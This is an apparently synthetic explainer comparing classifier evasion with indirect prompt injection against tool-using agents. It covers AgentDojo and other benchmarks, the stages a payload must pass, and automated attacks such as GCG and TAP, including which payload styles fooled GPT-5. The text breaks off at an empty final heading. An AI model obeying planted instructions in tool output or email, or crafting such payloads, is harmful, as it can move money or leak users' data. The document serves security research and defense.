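# Attacks on tool-using AI agents compared with classifier evasion

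## What are classifier evasion and a tool-using agent?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to resist them. For most of the field's history, the systems under attack were classifiers, such as spam filters, malware detectors and image recognisers. An attacker evades a classifier by altering an input so that the model gives it the wrong label. Since 2023, researchers have also studied attacks on AI agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it has finished a task. The attacker plants content where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a tool description, to make the agent take an action such as sending a payment to the wrong account or emailing a private file to a stranger.

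Both attacks manipulate a trained model's input at run time without changing the model itself. They differ in what the attacker can write and in what counts as success.

### Classifier evasion

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. The attacker looks for a change d to the input such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ e.

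‖d‖ is the size of the change, and e is the attacker's budget, the largest size allowed. The change is limited because the altered input must remain, for practical purposes, the same as the original. As *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) points out, a wrong label would be unremarkable if the new input did not resemble the old one. Tampering with the training data is a separate attack called poisoning.

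The usual name for these altered inputs, "adversarial examples", comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign a label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. They altered randomly chosen photographs until AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled them all as ostriches. A person could hardly see the changes, which had an average distortion of about 0.0065 over 64 examples, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

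Such changes reduce a network's accuracy far more than random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which made them hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Changes computed for the network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero. Between 2% and 87% of the altered digits also fooled networks that the attack had not used, depending on the pair of models.

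The budget has a different meaning in malware detection. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first published in 2013). Such a detector scores each file and flags it if the score is too high, so the attacker starts with a working malicious file and searches for the lowest-scoring version within a fixed distance of it. These detectors counted how often each of roughly 100 structural keywords occurred in a file. Adding objects to a PDF is easy, but removing them tends to corrupt it, so the attacker could only increase the counts, and the budget was the number of additions allowed.

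At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, 5 to 10 additions nearly always got a file past a linear classifier, which sums weighted counts. The weights are the same for every file, so the attacker can keep raising whichever count helps most. An attacker who could not inspect the detector did almost as well after training a stand-in on 100 files that the detector had labelled. Neither attacker has to hide the changes from people, but the file must still work as malware. Spam has a similar limit, since a message with too many changed words no longer conveys the spammer's offer.

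*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces evasion back to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. Attackers outside the laboratory often evade classifiers without mathematical methods. The taxonomy describes a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

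### One run of an agent

A classifier takes one input and returns one label, while an agent works through many rounds and does most of its reading after the task has begun. A banking assistant asked to pay a bill is an example of such an agent.

1. The developer's system prompt comes first. It tells the model what its role is and which rules apply.
2. Next come the tool descriptions. For each tool the model gets a name, a text explaining what the tool does, and a list of parameters. This assistant has one tool that reads files and another that sends money.
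3. The user's request follows: pay the December bill, which is in a certain file.
4. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the file-reading tool and the file. Ordinary software outside the model carries out the call.
5. The same software appends the tool output, in this case the text of the bill, to the conversation.
6. The model processes the whole conversation again and produces its next decision. It calls the payment tool, with the amount and the account number it found in the bill. When the confirmation comes back, the model writes a closing answer and the run ends.

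*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes this cycle of reasoning, action and observation as the typical design. It also describes a step that users never see, in which the software converts the entire conversation into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, before each decision. The software inserts special markers to show where the system prompt, the user's message or a tool output begins. Only these markers separate the parts. The model has no protected place for instructions, and it processes the text of the bill through the same attention mechanism as the request to pay it.

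Suppose someone else wrote the bill and added a sentence addressed to the assistant. That sentence is in the same sequence as the user's request. Developers train these models to follow instructions in their context, and a model is likely to follow one wherever it came from. Developers can also train a model to give less weight to text that follows the marker in front of the bill, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will. The agent can't ignore what its tools return, because it needs the amount and the account number from the bill.

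### Indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues named this attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Earlier researchers had assumed that the person prompting the model was its user. The planted content is the payload, and the injection point is a place where the attacker can write and the agent will later read.

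An attacker can place a payload on a public web page for a search to retrieve, or send it by email. A user can also introduce it by copying text from the attacker's site and pasting it into a chat. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat assistant, on code-completion tools and on test applications they had built. The Bing assistant in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser could read the page the user was viewing, and they found that instructions on the page affected the assistant even when the user could not see them. They liken processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

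Attacking a tool-using agent requires much less than evading a malware detector. A payload can be a few sentences of ordinary prose, so the attacker doesn't have to minimise a score or train a stand-in model. Optimisation methods for writing payloads also exist. The attacker does need write access to something the agent will read.

That access can take two forms. A tool-scoped attack works through a tool's description, selection, parameters or provider. An environment-scoped attack leaves the tools intact and works through content or state that the agent meets during its task. The environment is everything outside the model that the agent reads or changes. Both names are descriptive labels, not standard terms in the field.

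People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get output that the developer trained the model to withhold. Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, who tries to override the application developer's instructions. Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, and Vassilev and colleagues note that it often harms the user.

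The wording may be the same in all of these, since an indirect injection can use jailbreaking techniques. It often doesn't need them, because safety training against jailbreaks targets prohibited content, and an injected request may contain none. For example, one attacker goal in the AgentDojo benchmark, described below, is to have the agent make a reservation at the most expensive hotel in Paris. The agent should make that reservation if the user asks for it, so the request is an attack only because it comes from someone else.

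### The NIST and ATLAS categories

Security teams commonly look these attacks up in two public catalogues, the NIST taxonomy and *ATLAS* (2020), a knowledge base of attack techniques against AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE keeps up to date. The entries below follow ATLAS version 2026.07.

| Attack | Source of the malicious input | NIST category | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier evasion | Anyone who can submit or alter an input | Evasion (NISTAML.022), predictive AI | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015), predictive AI |
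| Jailbreaking | The user | Part of direct prompting attacks (NISTAML.018), generative AI | LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), generative and agentic AI |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | Part of direct prompting attacks (NISTAML.018), generative AI | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct (AML.T0051.000), generative and agentic AI |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), generative AI | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001), generative and agentic AI |

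Both catalogues put evasion and prompt injection under different kinds of system. Vassilev and colleagues divide systems at the top level into predictive AI, which includes classifiers, and generative AI. They attribute indirect injection to generative models combining the data and instruction channels, which lets anyone who controls a resource the model reads insert instructions through the data channel. Agents, which get only a brief section, inherit the weaknesses of the models inside them, and tools increase the potential harm because a hijacked agent can run code or send data out.

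MITRE's catalogue covers agents in more detail. It has a separate technique, AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), for attackers who use their access to an agent to operate its tools. Describing an attack like the one on the banking assistant therefore takes at least two entries, one for inserting the instruction and one for the payment. In November 2025 MITRE added a "triggered" form of prompt injection, for agents only, in which a user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets off the payload.

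Classifier evasion and attacks on agents can overlap in deployed systems. Many agents have a detector that labels incoming content as safe or malicious. If the detector is based on a trained model, it is a classifier, and evading it can be one step in an attack on the agent it protects.

### AgentDojo

Much of the research on agents measures attacks with one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates applications in which an agent has to complete ordinary tasks while some of the data it reads may be hostile. The first version has four task suites.

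| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Attacker tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, cloud drive) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages, files) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, restaurants, car rental) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (transfers, statements, bills) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

Each suite pairs every user task with every attacker task. Across all suites, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker tasks produce 629 security tests. The tasks vary widely in difficulty. Some user tasks take up to 18 tool calls, and the attacker's goals range from sending a harmless email to leaking a two-factor authentication code.

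Each test starts from a stored state of the environment, such as an inbox with messages in it, a calendar, and a list of transactions. The state has placeholders in fields where an outsider could realistically write, such as the body of an email. The benchmark also stores the sequence of tool calls that solves each user task, so the designers can put payloads where the agent will look. The attack under test fills the placeholders, and the agent then works on the user's request.

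After the run, two functions written in ordinary code score the result. A utility function checks whether the agent did what the user wanted by examining its answer and comparing the environment before and after the run. A security function checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for example whether money reached the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to have a language model judge the outcome, because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too. Checking the environment is also stricter than reading the transcript, because an attack doesn't count as successful if the agent announces a transfer without making it.

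This gives three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without adversarial side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal.

An agent can have a low attack success rate because its model is too weak to carry out the attacker's task. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this is because weak models often failed to complete the attacker's task even after they started following the injected instructions. The success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the utility figures. The benchmark can also give an agent the attacker's task as a plain user request, which Hofer and colleagues describe as a baseline for what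 the attacker could achieve under the best conditions.

AgentDojo has grown since its release and remains in wide use. Hofer and colleagues count more than 900 combinations of user and attacker tasks, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through AgentDojo's four suites. Most attacks in the first version used generic wording that was not tailored to the model or defence. Its designers meant others to add adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises with knowledge of the defence. The original design also puts every payload in the environment's data and assumes the tools are not malicious. It therefore measures environment-scoped attacks, and a good score is no evidence of how an agent handles a malicious tool description.

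## What changes when the target acts instead of classifying?

An attacker who fools a tool-using agent doesn't need a person to act on the model's mistake. When a spam filter mislabels a message, the spammer gains nothing until someone opens the message and falls for it, whereas an agent that follows a planted instruction can send money itself. But the attacker has to bring about a sequence of steps instead of one wrong label, and the attempt can fail at any of them.

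| | Classifier evasion | Attack on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A wrong label | A changed state of the world, such as a payment, a deleted file or leaked data |
| What limits the attacker | The size or kind of change to an input | Which places the attacker can write to and the agent will read |
| Number of decisions | One per input | Usually several per task, each depending on the earlier ones |
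| Feedback | Often a label or a score for every attempt | Often only the final outcome, and sometimes nothing |
| Who might notice | A person who looks at the altered input | The user, a detector, an action check, or someone who later reads the logs |
| Cost when the defence fails | A wrong label, which may or may not lead to harm | The harm itself, up to whatever the agent's permissions allow |

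The same language model can classify a page or act on it, so researchers can compare the two directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built test pages around prompt injections, most of which came from live websites. They asked models to classify each page as safe or malicious, and separately gave fifteen of those models an ordinary task on the same page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, that model also flagged the page in the classification test. Some of those flags are weak evidence of detection, because several models flagged many clean pages too (Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 69% of them in the page format used for this comparison). Still, the ability to detect an injection clearly doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged the page and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2%.

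An attack's success rate can also depend on what the attacker wants from the agent. Chen and colleagues ran an automated attacker that made up to 64 attempts per task and revised the injection after each failure. When the goal was only to alter the agent's answer, the attacker succeeded on 41% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 81% against GPT-5.5. When the goal required a change to files, messages or other stored data, the figures fell to 8% and 29%. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek V3.1, at 97% and 90%. A single success rate that combines both kinds of goal can therefore hide how often an agent does something harmful.

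An attacker's limits are harder to define for agents than for image classifiers. Researchers could compare attacks on images because they agreed on a limit, such as changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that prompt injection has no equivalent. An injection can be any text, and it can steer the agent gradually over several turns, so nobody has found a simple standard problem on which to compare defences. They also give the opposing view, that the pixel limit was always a simplified stand-in and the field has moved on to real security problems.

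Attackers of agents are limited more in where they can make changes than in how large those changes can be. WASP, a benchmark for browsing agents, uses copies of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. Most elements on its pages are fixed parts of the interface, such as the button for posting a comment, and *Heads of Security* (2026) points out that an attacker can't modify them. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticises earlier work for letting the attacker rewrite any part of the environment, which is useful for stress-testing a defence but overstates what a real outsider can do. A defender can often list the places where outsiders can write, whereas the possible small changes to a photograph are too numerous to list.

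Attackers also usually get poorer feedback from an agent than from a classifier. Rando and colleagues note that an agent may call tools many times before it finishes, and that researchers often can't see the intermediate outputs they would need to refine an attack. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant. Participants couldn't see what the assistant wrote, but the organisers told them which objectives each submission had met, and failed attempts carried no penalty. Real attackers would rarely get such help. Even so, teams that eventually succeeded had made an average of 89 submissions before first getting past a text classifier, and 506 before first getting past a language model that judged each email. Both numbers varied enormously between teams.

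An agent's user is the person most likely to notice an attack, but tends to look at the result and may never see the payload. *SecPO* (2026) reports 140 successful attacks on a model that its developers had trained to resist injection. In 75 of them, the agent also completed the user's task. In one case, the user asked for a repair to a software environment, and a project's README file listed an unrelated piece of insecure code as a requirement. The agent did both, so the user got a working repair and had little reason to look further.

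*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, observes that injection can cause data disclosure or unauthorised changes once a model has credentials or a means of acting. A wrong label can also do serious harm, for instance by letting malware into a hospital's network, but an agent does the damage directly, and its permissions limit how much it can do.

### The ToolHazard threat model

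The formula for evasion, f(x + d) ≠ f(x), has no place for tools, for state or for the order of events. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, a system for generating test environments, give a definition that includes all of these. An environment e has three parts:

e = ⟨E, R, T⟩.

E is the state, meaning the stored objects and their current values. R is the set of rules for how the state may change, and T is the set of tools. For the banking assistant in the previous section, E would include the account balance and the stored bills, R might forbid payments larger than the balance, and T would contain the file reader and the payment tool.

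Given a user's request q, the agent A produces a trajectory τ, a record of alternating actions a and observations o:

τ = (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ) ~ A(q, e).

The sign ~ means that the trajectory is a random draw, so the same agent may take a different route if given the same request again. In Mou and colleagues' benchmark, a task takes between 15 and 16 steps on average.

The attacker picks a writable location ℓ in the state and puts a payload δ there before the agent runs:

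e′ = Inject(e, ℓ, δ), τ′ ~ A(q, e′).

The attack succeeds if the payload triggers an unintended or unsafe tool action. The attacker can't alter the user's request, the system instructions, the tools' code or the model's parameters. The definition covers only environment-scoped attacks, since a tool-scoped attack would change the tools. Mou and colleagues also consider only agents that call tools through a programming interface, which excludes browser agents.

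In this model, δ can be any size, but the choice of ℓ limits the attacker because a payload has no effect unless it appears in an observation. Mou and colleagues call a location an attack point if it holds free text, some operation can write to it and some operation can read from it. The body of an email qualifies, while an identification number or a timestamp doesn't. They then check whether the agent reads the location during ordinary tasks. Of 191 working environments, only 88 contained an attack point that passed this check. That share comes from synthetic environments, so it is weak evidence about real ones. The test also favors the attacker, who has the same tools as the agent, whereas a real outsider may be unable to use the operation that writes to a given field.

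### The stages a payload must pass

Suppose an attacker sends the banking assistant's user a fake bill containing an instruction to pay a different account. Six things must happen before the attacker keeps any money.

1. The payload is delivered. The false bill reaches the folder where the user keeps bills.
2. The agent reads it. The assistant opens that file, and the text enters the model's context.
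3. The model adopts it, treating the planted sentence as something to carry out.
4. The model turns it into a valid action, a call to the payment tool with the right account number and an amount that the tool accepts.
5. The system permits the action. No detector, action check, spending limit or request for confirmation stops it.
6. The result stays uncorrected. Neither the user nor the bank reverses the payment in time.

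The order can vary a little. A detector that screens incoming files, for example, acts before the model reads them.

Many experiments skip the first two stages. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, note that earlier tests often put the payload in the user's latest email and then had the user ask about the latest email. When they placed ordinary malicious text in 11 standard document collections and ran natural search queries, the search system never retrieved it, because legitimate documents always matched the queries better. But they also found that an attacker who tailors the text to the search system can get it retrieved almost every time. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, describe a defense at this stage, a filter that decides which search results may enter the model's context.

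An agent can adopt an attacker's instruction and still fail to carry it out. According to *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), WASP has one score for whether the agent was diverted at any point and another for whether it finished the attacker's task. An attack on an agent needs exact tool calls, which Hofer and colleagues consider a qualitatively different challenge from influencing a single output. One attacker task in AgentDojo consists of two unrelated actions, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that the model often completed only one of them. AgentDojo also counts a transfer to the wrong account as a failed attack, even when the agent was trying to obey the attacker.

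An agent can also fail to act for reasons unrelated to security, so an attack success rate of zero doesn't necessarily show that it resisted the attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, with its default instructions, had a rate of zero in some trials. The transcripts showed it often put off financial actions when details were missing. The researchers therefore added an instruction telling the agent that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification.

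Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a contest that counted how many attacks passed each of several stages. In its first phase, participants made about 371,000 submissions, and the attacker's email reached the assistant in 362,000 of them, partly because two of the four difficulty levels always included the email. About 180,000 emails then escaped detection. Of these, 7,200 led the assistant to call its email-sending tool, 6,100 had the right destination, and 3,000 also had the right content. Fewer than 1% of submissions passed every stage. Neither the contest nor benchmarks that inspect the environment at the end of a run measure how often someone corrects the damage afterwards.

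*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides the process differently, with prompt injection as the first of seven stages. Later stages include gaining privileges, persisting in the agent's memory and spreading to other systems. This describes a longer campaign, in which the attacker keeps using the agent after the first success. Attackers may skip or merge these stages, as they may with the six above.

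### Why small chances add up, and why the sum misleads

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 80% of payloads get delivered and read, that the model adopts 10% of those, that it turns 60% of the adopted ones into a valid action, and that 50% of those actions go through and stay uncorrected. The chance of success per encounter is

0.8 × 0.10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.024, or 2.4%.

If an agent encounters 100 such payloads, and the encounters are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.024)¹⁰⁰, or about 91%. A defence that halves one of the four numbers and leaves the others unchanged reduces the chance per encounter to 1.2%, but the chance over 100 encounters is still about 70%. To bring that below 5%, the defender would have to reduce the chance per encounter to about 0.05%, a nearly fiftyfold reduction from 2.4%.

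Multiplying the stages' pass rates is sound if each rate covers only payloads that passed the earlier stages. But a defender who changes one rate may also change the others. An attacker who rewrites a payload to get past a detector may make it less effective on the agent, and there is some evidence of this trade-off in the contest data. The organisers recorded what the assistant did even with emails that a detector had caught. Of 183,000 detected emails, 34,000 (19%) triggered the tool, compared with 4% of undetected ones. If detection had been unrelated to whether an email triggered the tool, about 20,000 undetected emails would have triggered it, nearly three times the actual number. Some of this gap may arise because the figures combine 40 contest settings with different models and defences.

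The second assumption behind the 91% figure, that encounters are independent and have the same odds, can fail in either direction. In an extreme case, the payload could always work on 2.4% of users' agent set-ups and never on the rest. A given user's risk would then still be 2.4% after a hundred encounters with the same payload.

Real attackers also learn from their failures. Chen and colleagues report how often the original injection worked and how often the attacker succeeded within 64 attempts, which allows a rough check.

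- Against Sonnet 5, the original injections worked on 2.05% of tasks. Sixty-four independent attempts at that rate would succeed on 73% of tasks, but the attacker succeeded on only 31%.
- Against GPT-5.5, the original injections worked on 0.49% of tasks. Independence would predict 27%, and the attacker reached 65%.
- Against Kimi K2, they worked on 0.59%. The prediction would be 32%, and the attacker reached 95%.

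Extrapolating from a fixed attack's success rate as if repeated attempts were independent poorly predicts what a persistent attacker will achieve. Revising the attack made later attempts much stronger against GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2. On most tasks, no revision succeeded against Sonnet 5, so extra attempts helped less than the extrapolation implies.

Different models also tend to fail on the same tasks. Chen and colleagues attacked seven models on 1,024 tasks, with injections tailored to each model, and the attacks succeeded against all seven on 284 tasks. If the models had failed independently, that number would have been about 127. Sonnet 5 was the hardest to attack, and on about 90% of the tasks where it failed, the other six all failed too. Having a second model repeat the work would therefore catch fewer attacks than multiplying the two failure rates suggests.

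Mou and colleagues found that payloads worked more often when the agent encountered them early in a task and when they appeared near the end of a tool's response.

### Problem-space attacks

Malware researchers had already dealt with some of these difficulties. A malware detector first converts an app into a list of numbers, called features, which record, for example, whether the app asks for a certain permission. An attacker can calculate which features to change, but then has to produce a real app that has those features and still works. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of number lists the feature space. The two nearly coincide for images, because the attacker can set each pixel directly, but there is usually no way to calculate a program from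 its features.

They set out four constraints on any attack in the problem space.

- Available transformations: the changes the attacker is able to make, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics: the altered object must still do its job, which the attacker can check with automated tests.
- Plausibility: the object must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive any clean-up before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

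Meeting these constraints has side effects. Suppose that an app has features x and the attacker wants to shift them by d. Inserting working code also brings in whatever that code needs in order to run, so the altered app z′ ends up with the features

φ(z′) = x + d + η,

where φ is the conversion from app to features and η stands for the side-effect features. The attacker usually can't calculate η beforehand, and it may push the detector's score in either direction. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful attack in feature space is necessary for one in the problem space but not sufficient. The attacker must also know a real change that produces the shift.

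Researchers tested an evasion attack on DREBIN, an Android malware detector, and on a version that other researchers had hardened against evasion. The attack copied working pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. It only added code, so the malicious functions stayed intact. Using a dataset of 170,000 apps, the researchers generated thousands of apps that evaded detection, taking a few minutes per app on average. The constraints made the attack harder to design, but it was still practical.

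All four constraints have counterparts in attacks on agents. The available transformations become the places where the attacker can write. Preserving semantics means that a disguised payload must still lead to the attacker's goal. Plausibility matters if a person might read the email or page. Preprocessing includes converting a web page into plain text or a screenshot, which Chen and colleagues point out can remove or alter an injection.

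The comparison with malware is limited because a payload contains only a request. Once malware gets past the detector, the victim's computer runs its code as written, whereas an agent has to work out how to carry out the request and may refuse, misunderstand or get the details wrong. Relying on the agent also makes the attacker's work easier in one respect because, as Hofer and colleagues observe, the agent's context usually already contains the format of the tool calls and the details of the environment, so the payload only has to steer the model towards using them.

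### What carries over from research on classifiers

Classifier evasion carries over most directly to the detectors that protect agents, because a detector is itself a classifier. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) fully or substantially broke all 12 defences they tested, and they write that detectors share the weaknesses of other neural networks. Research on images had shown years earlier that an attacker can fool a classifier and its detector at the same time. Similarly, an attack on an agent must look harmless to the detector and still get the agent to do what the attacker wants, much as altered malware must look harmless and still run.

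Nasr and colleagues first call jailbreaks and prompt injections instances of the "exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers had studied for a decade. This may seem to conflict with their later conclusion that evaluating defences for language models "has more in common with the field of computer security" than with the study of adversarial examples.

Attackers can study a defence and design an input against it, whether the target is a classifier or a tool-using agent, so stopping a fixed list of old attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. Image researchers learned this after simple variants of known attacks repeatedly broke published defences. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers have ignored this lesson in much of their work on language models.

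For image classifiers, an algorithm that follows the model's gradient takes little compute and finds adversarial inputs more reliably than any person can. A researcher could learn a good deal about a new defence by running such an algorithm against it. In computer security, people find most serious flaws by studying one particular system, using automated tools as aids. Finding attacks on language models has so far resembled computer security, because text is hard to optimise and skilled people still find attacks that the algorithms miss.

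Agents are harder to evaluate than image classifiers because the tester must assume an attacker who adapts, but has no standard algorithm that can substitute for one. When an automated attack on an agent fails, the defence may be strong, or the algorithm may have searched badly.

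## Do the methods that fool classifiers work on agents?

The basic method of classifier evasion, changing an input repeatedly and keeping the changes that help, also works on agents, but gradients are much less useful than they were against image classifiers. In one comparison, a language model that rewrote ordinary prose after each failure hijacked a small open model about twice as often as an algorithm that chose tokens by gradient. The language model didn't need access to the target's weights.

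### Two kinds of automated search

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adapts gradient attacks on images to text. An attacker can shift every pixel of an image slightly in the direction the gradient gives, but text doesn't allow such small steps because each position holds a discrete token. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to estimate which token replacements might help. It tests a batch of them on the model, keeps the best and repeats the process. The result is usually gibberish around a plain statement of the attacker's goal. An attacker needs access to a model's weights to run GCG on it.

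Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) needs only the ability to query the target. An attacker language model writes several candidate payloads in readable prose, and a judge language model scores the target agent's responses to them. TAP drops the weakest candidates, and the attacker model rewrites the rest using the score, the agent's reply and any tool calls.

Researchers developed both methods for jailbreaking, and Hofer and colleagues adapted them to agents. They describe the attacker's problem as a choice of text:

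x*_adv = arg max P(y* | C(x_fixed, x_adv)).

Here x_fixed is everything the attacker can't change, such as the system prompt, the user's request and the tool descriptions. The attacker's text is x_adv, and C places it inside content the agent will read, such as the body of an email. The attacker looks for the x_adv that makes a chosen output y* most probable.

A task-universal attack uses a single text for many situations, so the attacker doesn't have to know what the user will ask for. It maximises the sum of the same probability over k example cases:

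x*_adv = arg max Σᵢ P(y*ᵢ | C(x_fixed,ᵢ, x_adv)), for i = 1 to k.

GCG can calculate these probabilities from the weights. TAP can't, so the judge's score takes their place.

Hofer and colleagues mostly set y* to a sentence in which the agent agrees to the attacker's request, rather than to the exact tool call. The tool call is the more obvious target, but it is a long piece of structured text in which one misplaced character can make the call invalid. In a small comparison, attacks succeeded about 13% of the time with the agreement sentence and about 5% with the exact call.

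### GCG and TAP on AgentDojo

Hofer and colleagues chose five user tasks and four attacker tasks from each of AgentDojo's four suites, which gave 80 pairs. They repeated each search four times and ran the agent six times on every resulting payload. GPT-5 wrote TAP's payloads, and GPT-5-mini judged the responses.

| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, one task at a time | 44.6% | 4.5% |
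| TAP, task-universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| GCG, one task at a time | 23.0% | Under 1% (text optimised on open models) |
| GCG, task-universal | 24.1% | Under 1% (text optimised on open models) |

GPT-5's 4.7% average doesn't show how many tasks were vulnerable. Universal TAP succeeded at least once in four attempts on 30% of the pairs, compared with about 14% for the single-task version. The 30% figure matters more to an attacker who can make several attempts.

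TAP's lead on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, varied by suite. In the Workspace suite, universal GCG did at least as well. In the Slack suite, single-task TAP succeeded about 67% of the time, but plainly stating the attacker's goal worked about a quarter of the time. TAP was also faster, taking about 2.4 hours for a universal search, compared with 21.9 for GCG.

The researchers then tested whether GCG's gradient helped. They changed the program to propose random token replacements, while still testing them on the model and keeping the best. On Slack and Workspace tasks with Qwen3-4B, this version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. Surrounding the attacker's goal with random characters, without any search, did much worse than GCG. So the benefit came from testing and selection, and the gradient added little. This comparison covers only one small model and two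 suites, but Hofer and colleagues note that Nasr and colleagues also found gradient methods the least effective of those they tried on AgentDojo.

TAP depends heavily on the model that writes the payloads. With GPT-5-mini as the writer instead of GPT-5, universal TAP's success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%. The single-task version fell less, from 44.6% to 36.6%, probably because a text that only has to work on one task is easier to write. Because of its safety training, the writer model sometimes refused to produce a payload or produced one that warned the target not to trust the text.

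### Why apparent compliance is not a completed action

GCG optimises only for the agent's first response, but the attack needs exact tool calls, often over several steps. A payload that makes the agent likely to agree to a transfer may still fail when the agent has to look up an account, read another tool output and fill in the amount.

The text also has to reach the model intact. Agents often receive tool outputs in structured data formats that unusual characters can break, so Hofer and colleagues limited GCG to printable characters. Because a model may split the same string into different tokens once other text surrounds it, they also discarded any candidate whose tokens changed when they converted it to text and back. Readable prose probably suffers less from both problems, which may be part of TAP's advantage. Hofer and colleagues put more weight on the difficulty of the search, arguing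 that the effect of swapping tokens is too irregular for a local gradient to guide the search well.

TAP's judge often counted an attack as successful when the agent appeared to comply but did not complete the action. On Qwen3-4B, AgentDojo's own checks confirmed only 52.3% of the successes the judge reported. The judge missed no real successes, so relying on it would have nearly doubled the success count. On GPT-5, the checks confirmed only 29.4%, so relying on the judge would have more than tripled the count. The judge was still right in 85.9% of all GPT-5 cases, because most attacks failed and it usually classified those correctly.

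Some of this error was deliberate. The judge received only the agent's first response and was instructed to reward signs of intent and partial progress, which gives the search more information than a yes or no would. But a poor judge also leads the search to waste attempts on payloads where the agent only promises to act. A better judge might make TAP stronger, and the 45.2% is not an upper limit.

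*Learning to Inject* (2026) describes training an attacking model with a reward that depends on whether the agent carried out the injected action and whether it finished the user's task. The attacking model gets this reward only at the end of a run, so it learns little from most of the text it tries. The training method also requires knowing whether the user's task succeeded, which is realistic in a simulation the attacker controls or in a developer's own tests.

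### Transfer between models

Adversarial images often fool networks other than the one the attacker used to make them. Hofer and colleagues tested whether GCG's text also works on other models. They took the payloads from 20 task pairs on which GCG had succeeded against Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models.

Universal payloads that succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B succeeded 36.0% of the time on Qwen3-32B and 22.3% on a much larger Qwen model that reasons before answering. They mostly failed outside the Qwen family, succeeding less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the payloads were optimised on one small model, and optimising on several at once might produce text that transfers better.

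TAP's universal payloads lost little effectiveness on the same small model, Qwen3-4B, when the researchers moved them to the Travel suite, which the search had never used. On GPT-5, their success in that suite fell to zero.

The kind of text that worked also differed between models. Qwen3-4B often followed text written as an order from someone in authority, sometimes on the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders. The payloads that worked against it resembled ordinary business documents or presented the attacker's action as a required step in the user's task. A detector for commanding language could catch the fake orders but would have much more trouble with the payloads that worked against GPT-5. GPT-5 also stopped some attacks by asking the user for more details, even when the payload included an instruction not to.

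### IterInject and AdapTools

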